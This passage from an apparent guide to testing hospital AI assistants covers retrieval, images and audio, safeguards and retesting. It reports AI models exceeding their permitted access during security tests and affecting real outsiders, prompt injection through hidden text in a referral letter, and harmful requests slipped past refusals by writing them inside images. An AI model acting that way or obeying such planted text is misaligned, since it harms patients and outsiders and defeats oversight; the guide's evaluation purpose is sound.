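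Retrieved text can also contain instructions. A referral letter might include hidden text telling the assistant to add other patients' details to its summary. Checking permissions first limits the damage to records the employee could already open, but the assistant could still send those details to someone else. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend that software label retrieved text as untrusted and never let it authorise an action. They also recommend logging the identifiers of retrieved documents, which lets a hospital trace whose records a leak involved, though the log then needs its own access rules.

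Retrieval does have one clear privacy advantage over fine-tuning on patient records. The hospital can delete a patient's file from the store, the index and any saved copies more easily than it can remove memorised text from a model's weights.

### Bias in what the search finds

Ni and colleagues point out that both the choice of documents and the model's use of them can introduce unfairness. A search that matches words may work badly for a patient who writes in dialect or in Spanish, because the message shares fewer words with records in standard English, and the assistant would then have less evidence about that patient. The documents may also contain prejudice. For example, an old note may call a patient "difficult", and the model could repeat or act on that description.

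The paired test can show where a difference arises. The tester runs each pair of records once with live search, then again with identical documents for both versions. If the referral decision differs in 40 of 1,000 pairs with live search but only 15 with identical documents, differences in the search results probably explain most of the 40. If the number stays near 40, the more likely cause is the model or chance variation between runs. Identical documents can still be prejudiced, so someone also has to read a sample of them.

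### A test plan

The hospital should first write questions based on invented records and mark the passage that answers each one. The tester then runs every question under five conditions, keeping the model, instructions and settings the same, and saves the full input for each run.

| Documents in the input | What the result shows |
|---|---|
| Whatever the live search returns | How often the whole system is wrong |
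| The passage with the answer, supplied by hand | Errors the model makes even with the right evidence |
| Passages on the topic without the answer | Whether the model abstains or guesses |
| Random passages | How much the model relies on its training despite instructions |
| None | How the model behaves without retrieval |

An and colleagues found that, when given random, irrelevant documents, Phi-3 Medium answered 28.8% of 445 harmless questions correctly, compared with 1.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Phi-3 was using knowledge from its training, which would be a problem for an assistant that should report only what is in the documents it is given.

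The live results can be divided as follows:

error rate = h · e₁ + (1 − h) · e₀

Here h is the share of questions for which the search finds the right passage, e₁ is the error rate when it does, and e₀ is the error rate when it does not. Suppose h is 80%, e₁ is 5% and e₀ is 40%. The system is wrong 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 12% of the time. Perfect search would reduce this to 5%, while a model that made half as many errors with the right passage would reduce it only to 10%. The hospital should therefore improve the search first. The estimate for perfect search assumes that the questions the search missed are no harder than the rest, which the tester can check by giving the model the right passages for those questions by hand.

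The tester should repeat the five conditions with harmful requests, using documents from the hospital's own collection, and include some conversations of several turns.

Permissions need a separate test with two accounts, each allowed to open the files of different invented patients. The tester uses each account to ask about the other account's patients, by name and by description, then searches the model's saved inputs and its answers for details planted in those patients' files. If a forbidden passage appears in the input, the permission check has failed, even if the model did not repeat it.

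## Adding images, audio and documents

Besides retrieved text, many systems accept photographs, recordings and scanned letters. Each kind of input adds ways for a model to make things up, treat people unequally or reveal their identities.

### From pictures and sound to vectors

A language model turns each text token into a vector before processing it. In a common design, an encoder divides a picture into small squares and produces a vector z for each. A connecting layer then converts z into a vector h of the size the language model uses:

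h = Wz

Here W is a matrix that developers train on pictures paired with text. The language model receives these vectors along with those for the words of the question. An audio encoder similarly turns short slices of sound into vectors. According to *NoLan* (2026), the older open model LLaVA, for example, joins an image encoder called CLIP to a language model called Vicuna. Other developers train everything together. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a single network handles all of GPT-4o's text, images and audio.

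A system may pass a scanned letter to the model as an image, or it may first extract the words with text recognition software. An assessor should record which method the system uses, because if the text recognition software misreads a dose, the error can look like a hallucination by the model.

### Why refusals may not carry over

Safety training on text teaches a model how to respond to text vectors. If image vectors lie far from these, the model may not respond to a harmful picture as it would to the same content in words. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) describes safety-trained language models that became much less safe once developers added an image encoder. Adding even a blank picture could make such a model answer harmful requests that it refused as text alone. Models with a larger gap between image and text vectors were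 more likely to answer unsafely. Narrowing the gap during training helped preserve the original refusals without new safety data, which supports this explanation.

Other experiments compare text and images within one model. In a pilot study for *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a model responded safely 98.3% of the time when the text contained the hazard, but only 53.3% when the picture did. An example of a hazard in the picture is a patient asking "Can I take these together?" with a photograph of two medicines that interact dangerously.

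*Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) tested 100 harmful requests on three reasoning models with safety guidance in the prompt. Writing the requests inside an image instead of typing them raised their success rate from 0% to 51.5% for LLaVA-CoT, from 2% to 21% for MiMo-VL-7B-RL and from 25.3% to 39.2% for R1-OneVision. *Text2VLM* (2025) also found that models refused less often when text tests were converted into image form, especially on medical safety.

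A filter that checks only typed text will miss instructions inside a picture. For GPT-4V in 2023, OpenAI therefore extracted text from images and checked that too. The newer GPT-6 Astra did about as well as or better than GPT-5.6 Sol on disallowed requests that combined text and images. But the vision section of OpenAI's card for Astra reports only whether responses to such requests were safe, so a hospital can't learn from it how often the model misdescribes a picture or treats the people in it unequally.

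### Objects that are not in the picture

In an object hallucination, a model reports something that a picture does not show, such as a drip beside a patient who has none. *NoLan* tested LLaVA-1.5's image encoder alone on pictures in which the full model had hallucinated an object. The encoder's output usually showed whether the object was there, so the error usually arose later in the system.

One reason a model may name an absent object, according to *VisER* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026), is that the object suits the scene or follows naturally from the text already generated. After writing "the patient is in bed, connected to", a model may add a drip just because those words often come before one.

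*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) measured this pull with pairs of pictures, one ordinary and one that broke an expectation, such as how many wings a bird has. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on the ordinary pictures to 46.7% on the altered ones, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 70.7% to 46.6%. The prompts reminded the models of the usual expectation, so the drop could be smaller in normal use. Enlarged views of the relevant area helped these two models but helped several open models little or not at all.

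*Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of error using 2,170 questions about pictures. For four of the open models, the table shows the share of answers in each group that contained a hallucination.

| Model | Absent objects | Attributes of objects | Questions the model should decline | Misleading suggestions by the user |
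|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.5% | 27.8% | 88% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 14.0% | 28.6% | 98% | 25.5% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 20.5% | 25.6% | 99% | 30.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 21.5% | 41.6% | 100% | 51.5% |

All four almost always answered questions they should have declined, which a test limited to absent objects would not show. Newer models were not always better. Qwen3-VL-8B did worse than Qwen2.5-VL-7B in all four groups of questions. The percentages suggest that the group on absent objects had about 200 questions, in which case the difference there could be due to chance. GPT-5.2 also hallucinated more than GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Zhou and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning adds unsupported claims, but the models differ in too many ways to confirm this.

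A good score on questions about images doesn't prove that a model uses the images. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) examines why accuracy on some benchmarks stays stable when researchers weaken or remove the visual evidence. An assessor should therefore also ask the same questions without the images. If accuracy is 70% with them and 60% without, the images add only 10 percentage points.

Automated grading is also less reliable with these inputs. In *BEAR-Bench* (2026), which covers business and academic material, a model acting as judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.57 at detecting Gemini 3.1 Pro's hallucinations, where 0.5 is chance. When a hospital tests a model on images, clinicians should grade the answers themselves.

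These benchmarks do not compare a multimodal model with its text-only version. An assessor can partly make this comparison by replacing each picture with an accurate written description. If an error disappears, the model probably had trouble with the picture. If it remains, the more likely cause is the model's knowledge or reasoning.

### Changing only the voice or the face

If two people say the same sentence, a text-only model receives identical transcripts and can't treat the speakers differently except by chance. A model that receives the recordings can. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *VIBE*, tested this on 12 speech models with recordings of actors reading the same 12 sentences. They asked for hobby suggestions, stories, casting decisions, shopping profiles and job assessments. With two groups, their bias score is equivalent to

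score = 100 · ½ Σ |P₁(v) − P₂(v)|

where P₁(v) and P₂(v) are the shares of answers with value v, such as a particular hobby, in each group. If a model suggests cooking to 60% of women and 30% of men, and hiking to everyone else, the score is 30.

The average gender score was 14.0 for hobbies but only 1.9 for job assessments. The highest score, 45.9, was for hobby suggestions by the model DeSTA, which suggested cooking and yoga more often to women, and hiking and martial arts more often to men. A score of 46 means the distributions overlap by 54%, although the paper describes such distributions as barely overlapping. The low scores for job assessments are weak evidence of fairness, because most models gave nearly everyone the same middling assessment.

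Chance can produce a high score, particularly when there are few speakers. In the accent tests, Lin and colleagues found that a score of 5.6 for one model's hobby suggestions was statistically significant, while another model's score of 16.4 was not. They calculated significance by shuffling speakers between groups, keeping each speaker's recordings together because recordings of the same voice are not independent evidence.

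Accent can affect how helpful an answer is without making it less polite. In *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), answers to speakers with Eastern European accents won 31.6% of comparisons for helpfulness, or 42.5% excluding ties (142 wins and 192 losses), while 88% of comparisons for respectfulness were ties. The p-value for helpfulness rises from 0.007 to about 0.04 after a simple correction for testing six accents, and separate helpfulness ratings showed no significant overall effect. This is moderate evidence of a small difference. Testers should match the speed of the recordings, because *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) found that speaking rate affected results more than loudness did.

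In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited 48 photographs of people in six occupations. Each photograph had ten versions that differed in apparent race and gender but kept the same clothing and background. When asked which of two people earned more, GPT-5 chose the favoured group in about 92% of comparisons on average, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in about 93%. The models tended to choose men as earning more and women as safer to approach.

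Forced choices exaggerate small preferences, because a model with a slight but consistent leaning can choose the same person every time. In a more realistic test, models recommended a salary based on a portrait and a written biography. Changing only the face still changed the recommendations, but the size and direction of the gaps varied between models and occupations. The editing may also have changed a person's expression or apparent age. A hospital can adapt its paired test by attaching edited portraits to identical patient records.

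### Locations, faces and voices

A photograph can reveal where someone lives even without its location data. *Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 4,536 photographs from Flickr. Gemini 3.8 Flash placed 24.3% of them within 1 km of the true location, and GPT-6.1 Sol placed 17.2%. GeoRanker, a specialised tool, placed 25.1%, but only 12.1% when the researchers removed the test photographers' other pictures from its database. A general model may therefore be a greater risk than a specialised tool when the tool's database has no other pictures by the photographer.

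How accurately a model can locate a photo depends heavily on the type of picture. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4.1 placed 61% of images resembling social media posts within 1 km, but only 19.1% of a Flickr collection. About 85% of the social media images contained text, such as words on a sign. A model can be dangerous even if its average error is large. In *Not Where You Think* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash was off by 521 km on average, but its median error was only 9 km.

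*Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (2026) argues that the right amount of detail about a location depends on the picture, so a model could name a public landmark but should be vaguer about a private home. A tester should count both excessive detail about homes and needless vagueness about landmarks as failures.

*Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (2025) found that general models were not precise enough to recognise faces reliably, but a picture can also identify someone through other details, such as a name badge. The test items in *MultiPriv* (2025) include number plates, bank cards and records of movements. Refusing to discuss such details can be unhelpful. For example, a hospital that wants software to find and blur names before sharing a picture needs a model that will answer. When *PriCBMs* (2026) asked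 models to list the kinds of private information in a picture, models reached through an API often refused, while locally run models answered for every image.

A voice can identify a patient even if the transcript contains no name. The speech experiments above show that models respond to gender and accent, but they did not test whether a model can recognise an individual. Until a hospital has tested this, it should treat recordings as identifying data and delete them once staff have checked the transcript, unless it still needs the audio.

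### Private details in forms

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested whether models give out invented email addresses, telephone numbers and US Social Security numbers. In the disclosure test, they asked models for details visible in a picture of a form. In the retention test, they fine-tuned models on 1,000 pictures with written descriptions, then showed them other pictures and asked for details from the training data. Both tests used five tasks: direct requests, captions, questions about the picture, rephrasing and classification.

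The nine models all date from before 2025. The table shows how often they gave a correct Social Security number.

| Model | Weights | Visible in the form, direct request | Visible in the form, caption | From fine-tuning, direct request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Closed | 0% | 60% | Not tested |
| GPT-4V | Closed | 5% | 10% | Not tested |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Closed | 0% | 5% | Not tested |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Closed | 0% | 0% | Not tested |
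| Idefics2 | Open | 76% | 72% | 15% |
| Xgen-Phi3 | Open | 36% | 35% | 20% |
| Llava-1.6 | Open | 23% | 7% | 11% |
| PaliGemma | Open | 22% | 33% | 17% |
| Llava-1.5 | Open | 0% | 5% | 0% |

GPT-4o refused every direct request but included the number in 60% of captions. Most results for closed models are multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 attempts each. If so, a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%.

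The paper concludes that open models are more vulnerable, but the comparison is uneven. The disclosure results for Idefics2 are identical to those listed for its fine-tuned version, so the open models had probably already been trained on private details, which can itself weaken refusals. Llava-1.5 refused almost everything. PaliGemma never refused a direct request for a visible number but got only 22% right, so its low disclosure rate comes more from misreading numbers than from refusing.

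Reading a number from a form is also not necessarily a leak, since the user already has the form and may want help copying it. The retention test is stronger evidence of a privacy problem. A random nine-digit guess would match one of 1,000 stored numbers about once in a million attempts, so the 15% for Idefics2 must come from memorisation. But the test counted a match with anyone's number, which is easier to get than a match with a particular person's. It also had no text-only version for comparison, so it can't show whether pictures make memorisation worse.

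Chen, Li and colleagues also trained Idefics2 in three ways. Contrastive learning teaches a model to match pictures with their descriptions, supervised fine-tuning teaches it to reproduce the descriptions, and question-answer training teaches it to answer questions about the details. The table shows how often Idefics2 then revealed stored data.

| Training | Email, direct | Email, rephrasing | Phone, direct | Phone, rephrasing | Social Security, direct | Social Security, rephrasing |
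|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 14% | 25% | 1% | 29% | 2% | 25% |
| Supervised | 33% | 27% | 27% | 28% | 15% | 11% |
| Question-answer | 17% | 9% | 11% | 8% | 41% | 35% |

The paper ranks supervised fine-tuning as the riskiest training method and contrastive learning as the safest. That ranking fits the results of direct requests for email addresses and telephone numbers, but question-answer training leaked the most Social Security numbers. Contrastive learning looked safe for telephone numbers when the request was direct, but not when it was rephrased. An assessor therefore can't infer leakage from the training method alone, or from tests that use one type of data and one wording.

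### Tests to add for each kind of input

The assessor should first repeat the ordinary text tests on the multimodal version, because adding an encoder may involve further training of the language model. The assessor should then submit the same harmful requests in several forms: typed, typed with a blank picture attached, written inside a picture and, if the system accepts audio, spoken. Comparing the responses shows whether the model refuses a request in every form. The table lists the other tests, which should use invented records and people who have agreed to take part.

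| Input | Hallucination | Bias | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Ask about present and absent objects, with and without the picture; include some unusual scenes | Change only the apparent race or gender of a face, keeping the record identical | Ask for the location of homes and landmarks, and for people's names with badges visible and covered |
| Scanned documents | Compare answers from the scan with answers from an exact typed copy; include blurred and handwritten pages | Use equally legible forms with different names or languages | Request planted details directly, in captions and by rephrasing, from accounts with and without permission |
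| Recordings | Compare answers with a checked transcript; include silence and background noise | Have many speakers read the same words at a similar speed in different accents | Ask whether two recordings have the same speaker, and check stored audio as well as transcripts |

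## Checking the safeguards around the model

Two hospitals can run the same weights and still leak records at very different rates because their safeguards differ. Safeguards change what the model receives, what it can do and which of its answers reach the user. They also block or delay some legitimate work, so an assessor has to measure that as well as the harm they prevent.

### System prompts

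A system prompt can affect all three risks. A hospital might instruct its assistant to report only what the record contains, to ignore ethnicity when judging urgency, and to keep other patients' details out of its answers. Developers train models to give such instructions priority over the user's message, but this only makes the desired behaviour more likely. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which models struggled with complex constraints, particularly in long conversations.

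Broad instructions in a system prompt cause wrongful refusals. For example, an assistant told never to give medical advice may decline to explain a discharge letter. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also advise developers to assume that users may recover the system prompt, so it should contain no passwords or patient data.

System prompts can also create bias. Neumann and colleagues told six commercial models from 2024 which of 50 groups the user belonged to, then asked for descriptions of all 50 groups. Either the system prompt or the user's own message named the user's group. A separate program scored how negative each description was. For each described group j, the bias was

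B_j = max_i(s_ij) − min_i(s_ij)

where s_ij is the negativity of the description written for audience i. If the description of centrists scores 0.7 for one audience and 0.1 for another, B_j is 0.6. The table shows how much higher the average was when the system prompt named the group.

| Developer | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −0.003 (GPT-4o mini) | 0.127 (GPT-4o) |
| Anthropic | 0.227 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | 0.335 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
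| Google | 0.062 (Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B) | 0.197 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet accused centrists of preserving economic inequality when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, but gave a neutral description when that information was in the user's message instead.

The paper attributes the difference to where the information appeared, but the wording also differed. The system prompt also told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity", while the user's message only stated the identity. That extra instruction could explain much of the effect. A tester can separate the two causes by putting the same sentence in each position.

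Neumann and colleagues also asked the models to rank four cases by priority in 40 scenarios, such as organ transplants. For five of the six models, naming the user's group in the system prompt moved the rankings further from the baseline than naming it in the user's message. They measured the difference between rankings with Kendall's τ, which compares the order of every pair of cases and equals 1 when the rankings are identical. Four cases make six pairs, so swapping two neighbours reverses one pair and gives τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

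All six models are now old, but the experiment is a good reason to run paired tests with the full system prompt. Assembling that prompt may take some work, because the developer and the deployer can each add instructions that the other doesn't see. A memory feature may also add facts about the user.

### Input and output filters

An input filter checks a request before the model receives it, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. Either filter may block the text, flag it for a person to check, or remove part of it. Ji, Goldstein and Lohn (2023), in *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs*, explain that developers often train a separate model to do this filtering, using examples that people have labelled.

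A hospital could use filters to find patient numbers, insults or doses above a safe maximum, so filters can reduce all three risks. But these filters would miss an answer that identifies a patient only by description, or one that gives a wrong dose within the normal range. An output filter that can only check complete answers also delays them.

When harmful requests are rare, even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a filter screens one million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. If it detects 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, it flags 950 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones.

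| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |

Of the 10,940 flagged requests, 950 (8.7%) are harmful. Detecting every harmful request would raise this share only to 9.1%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 49%.

The share of flags that are correct also depends on who uses the system. If 1% of a public chatbot's requests are harmful, about half of the same filter's flags will be correct. If only 0.01% of requests from hospital staff are harmful, fewer than 1% of its flags will be correct, so a filter that suits the chatbot could be intolerable in a hospital.

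Anthropic's filters against jailbreaks had much lower measured refusal rates than this example. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early version increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, which is about 19 more refusals. It also increased the computation needed to produce answers by 23.7%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage system that needed only 3.5% as much extra computing as the previous generation. A probe screens all traffic using the model's internal activity and passes suspicious cases to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. In a December 2025 trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic. The classifier cleared about 99% of those cases, so the complete system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic.

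A refusal rate of 0.05% would produce at most 500 false alarms per million requests, compared with 9,990 in the invented example. The improvement since the first version is probably real, although the two trials used different models and traffic samples. Neither refusal rate measures how many harmful requests got through. A hospital also can't use a jailbreak filter's results to judge how well another filter would catch leaked patient records.

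An average false-alarm rate can also hide unequal treatment. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 0.8% of messages in standard English and 2.8% of messages in a dialect. If a tenth of messages are in the dialect, the overall rate is 1%, but messages in the dialect are wrongly blocked three and a half times as often as those in standard English. The tester should calculate the rate for each group.

Filters can stop covering some traffic without anyone noticing. According to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously overlooked eleven-month gap in a classifier. Deployers should regularly test every route that users have by sending harmless messages that the filter ought to flag.

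### Required citations and abstention thresholds

These two safeguards mainly reduce hallucination. When citations are required, software withholds any statement that lacks a link to a retrieved passage. This makes answers easier to check, but it also removes true statements for which the search found no support. A program can easily confirm that a link exists, but it is harder to confirm that the passage supports the statement. The legal research tools that Magesh and colleagues tested often cited passages that did not.

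An abstention threshold withholds answers whose confidence score is too low. Suppose a hospital tests an assistant on 1,000 questions with three settings.

| Minimum confidence | Questions answered | Wrong answers | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 137 | 0 |
| 70% | 850 | 62 | 75 |
| 90% | 600 | 12 | 275 |

Setting a 70% threshold prevents 75 wrong answers and withholds 75 correct ones. Raising it to 90% prevents another 50 wrong answers but withholds another 200 correct ones. That increase makes sense only if a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

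The threshold fails if the confidence scores are unreliable, as they often are after post-training. The threshold can also create a new inequality. If the assistant is less confident in Spanish, Spanish-speaking patients will get fewer answers, even to questions it would have answered correctly.

### Limits on tools and data

Limits on tools and data mainly reduce privacy exposure. Besides checking permissions before retrieval, a hospital can give the assistant read-only access, restrict where it may send messages and remove tools it doesn't need. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that an attack that would only produce bad text in a simple chatbot may, in a connected system, become a command to read, write or send data. They list human approval as one of the defences for tools. It suits actions that are hard to undo, such as sending a letter.

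Read-only access also limits the damage from a hallucination, because the assistant can't write a false allergy into the record. But access restrictions also prevent or delay some of the assistant's work. A doctor may have to send a referral by hand or wait for someone to grant access to another ward's files.

Limits on a model work only if the software enforces them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during security tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet. An assessor should therefore check from inside the running system that a forbidden connection fails, instead of relying on the system prompt or a settings page.

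### User verification

Verification establishes who is using the system and what they may do. A hospital can link the assistant to staff accounts, so a receptionist and a doctor see different records. This exposes less private information and makes misuse easier to trace. It doesn't make the model's answers more accurate, but a hospital can use it to restrict drug questions to staff trained to spot a wrong dose.

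If verification wrongly rejects 0.5% of 4,000 sign-ins a day, it blocks 20 sign-ins daily. Even one could matter in an emergency, so the hospital may need an emergency access route and a prompt review of each use. Verification also fails when staff share accounts or leave a workstation signed in, and it can't stop an authorised person from misusing their access.

Deciding whether to verify users' identities is harder for the operator of a public chatbot, because asking for identity documents would create another store of personal data and exclude people who lack them. The extra exposure of personal data would be difficult to justify for questions about medieval history.

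### Logging and retention

Logs reveal patterns that a filter misses when it checks each request separately. One request for a patient's address may be routine, but 200 such requests by one employee in an evening need an explanation. Logs also show whose records a leak involved and let a hospital trace how a false statement entered a summary. If staff record the outcomes, logs can show whether the assistant treats groups differently.

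Anthropic's investigation shows how useful old records can be. Its first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. In August 2026 Anthropic found a fourth incident in that set, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. The search found no further cases of similar or worse severity. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after 30 days, it could not have found the January incident this way.

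But every log that contains patient details is another copy that can leak. If 2,000 requests a day contain patient details, a 30-day log holds 60,000 of these requests and a one-year log holds 730,000. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang count insiders with access to logs as possible attackers, and recommend access controls and separation of duties.

A hospital can reduce this exposure by deleting the full text after a few weeks and keeping only the user, the time and the record identifiers for longer. Even those entries may reveal that someone attended a particular clinic. The host's copy remains after the hospital deletes its own. Shorter retention makes old incidents harder to investigate, so the hospital should base the retention period on how long it usually takes to discover misuse.

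Logging itself refuses nothing and adds little delay, but it prevents harm only if someone examines the logs in time to act.

### Human review

Human review can catch false statements, insulting language and misplaced personal details before they cause harm. If 5% of summaries contain an error and clinicians catch 80% of those, the share with an error falls to 1%. At two minutes each, checking 1,000 summaries takes more than 33 hours of staff time.

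The hospital should check the 80% figure by adding known errors to invented records and counting how many the reviewers find. The test should use the normal workload, because a clinician with ten minutes for one summary will probably find more of the errors than one with 40 summaries to check in a morning.

Like raters in preference training, reviewers see one case at a time, so they are unlikely to notice unequal treatment. They also need access to the data, which increases the privacy risk. A hospital could limit that risk by assigning the review to a clinician who already treats the patient.

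Combining safeguards may help less than their separate results suggest. Suppose a filter misses 5% of leaks and a reviewer misses 20%. If their mistakes are independent, together they miss 1%. But if the reviewer overlooks everything the filter misses, together they miss 5%, and the review adds no protection. The assessor therefore has to test them together.

### Hosted models and downloadable weights

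With a hosted model, the provider can filter every request on its own computers and correct a faulty filter for all customers at once. With downloadable weights, whoever runs the model decides whether to use any external safeguards. Ji and colleagues noted in 2023 that open models lead to uneven safeguards across products. A downloaded model keeps the refusals it learned in training, but a later developer can remove them.

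A developer's results for its hosted product can make the weights look safer than they are. If the hosted system leaks in 0.1% of attempts and its filter stops 95% of leaks, a hospital that downloads the weights without the filter should start from an estimated leak rate of 0.1%/0.05 = 2%.

Downloading the model still has a privacy advantage, because a hospital that runs it doesn't have to send records to an outside host. But the hospital then has to build, test and maintain its own safeguards. If the weights are on a server that staff can reach only through the assistant, they can't easily run the model without those safeguards.

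### Testing with and without safeguards

The assessor should send the same requests to the system with its safeguards on and off. Some of these requests should be legitimate, to measure wrongful refusals. According to the European Commission's code for developers, surrounding software can change how well safeguards work, and developers need to keep assessing them.

| Risk without safeguards | Risk with safeguards | Likely meaning |
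|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The safeguards work on these tests, and the risk returns if they fail |
| Low | Low | The model rarely causes the harm by itself, so the test says little about the safeguards |
| High | High | The safeguards do not control this risk |
| Low | High | A safeguard is causing the problem, such as a system prompt that biases decisions |

Turning off one safeguard at a time shows which ones matter. Suppose a system leaks in 6 of 1,000 attempts with all safeguards on. If it leaks in 9 without the output filter and in 50 without the access rules, the access rules provide most of the protection.

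A test without safeguards measures what the model may do if the safeguards fail, and its result does not apply to the protected product. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses tests that the UK's AI Security Institute ran on Claude Mythos 5. The testers had turned off the cyber safeguards that Anthropic uses on its general-release models and deliberately enabled internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the true rate under those conditions could be from about 11% to 35%.

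The incident also shows that such tests can harm outsiders. The institute no longer turns on internet access by default in its cyber tests. A hospital should turn safeguards off only in a separate copy of the system that contains invented patients and has no working connection to real records or email.

### Why a risk is low

A low measured risk can come from a model's limited capability or from effective safeguards. In two invented deployments, for example, an assistant might send a patient's record to the wrong person.

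| | Deployment A | Deployment B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in which the model would send the record if nothing stopped it | 0.1% | 5% |
| Share of these that the safeguards miss | 50% | 1% |
| Requests that cause a leak | 0.05% | 0.05% |

In A, the model usually can't operate the email tool. If the hospital installs a more capable model that raises the first figure to 5%, leaks would rise 50-fold to 2.5%. In B, the safeguards provide most of the protection, so turning them off would raise leaks 100-fold to 5%, while turning them off in A would only double leaks.

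This distinction was central to an outside review of Anthropic's safety claims in October 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the danger of catastrophic harm from misalignment, where a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. One claim, about capability, is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Other claims are about safeguards, which Anthropic considers likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from known misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if an unknown misalignment affects a model's behaviour pervasively.

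Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought, based on examples missing from the public version, that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

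The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers did not test the monitoring themselves, but they had access to the unredacted examples, so their doubts about the monitoring are more informative than an outsider's would be.

Limited capability is a temporary reason for confidence when models are improving quickly. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also cited it as one reason for agreeing that risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its own rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought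 the July models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for that risk.

A hospital should therefore record the reason for each low score next to the score. Its assistant may never have emailed a record to the wrong person only because the model can't use the email tool. In that case, the hospital needs a working limit on that tool before it installs a model that can use it.

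## Deciding which tests to repeat after a change

A hospital will keep changing its assistant after the first round of tests, for example by installing a new model version, adding a tool or adjusting a filter. Repeating every test after each change would be slow and expensive, but repeating only the most obvious one can miss harm elsewhere, because training that reduces one risk often changes others.

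### Side effects of reducing one risk

Meng and colleagues measured these side effects with a method they call CrossRiskEval. They took 32 models that developers had trained to reduce one kind of risk, and compared each with the same model before that training. Nine measures covered safety, fairness and privacy, three for each. They compared each model on the six measures outside the category its training targeted, which gave 192 comparisons. They excluded 26 in which the original score was close to zero and barely changed, leaving 166.

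They ran each model five times and calculated the relative change in its average score:

change = (score after − score before) / score before

The change was statistically significant in 128 of the 166 comparisons (77.1%), when chance would produce about eight such results. The risk rose in 83 of the 128 and fell in 45. Most of this imbalance comes from 14 models that other researchers had released, in which 41 risks rose and 8 fell. In the 18 models that Meng and colleagues trained, 42 rose and 37 fell. An assessor should therefore expect side effects but not assume that they are harmful.

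| Model | Training aimed to reduce | Other risk measured | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | Harmful answers | Agreement with stereotypes | 0.191 | 0.488 | +155.5% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | Harmful answers | Email addresses extracted | 0.338 | 0.541 | +60.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Harmful answers | Requests for private data not refused | 0.024 | 0.312 | about +1,220% |
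| Gemma 2 2B | Bias | Harmful requests not refused | 0.190 | 0.297 | +56.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Privacy exposure | Harmful requests not refused | 0.371 | 0.502 | +35.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Harmful answers | Agreement with stereotypes | 0.750 | 0.291 | −61.1% |

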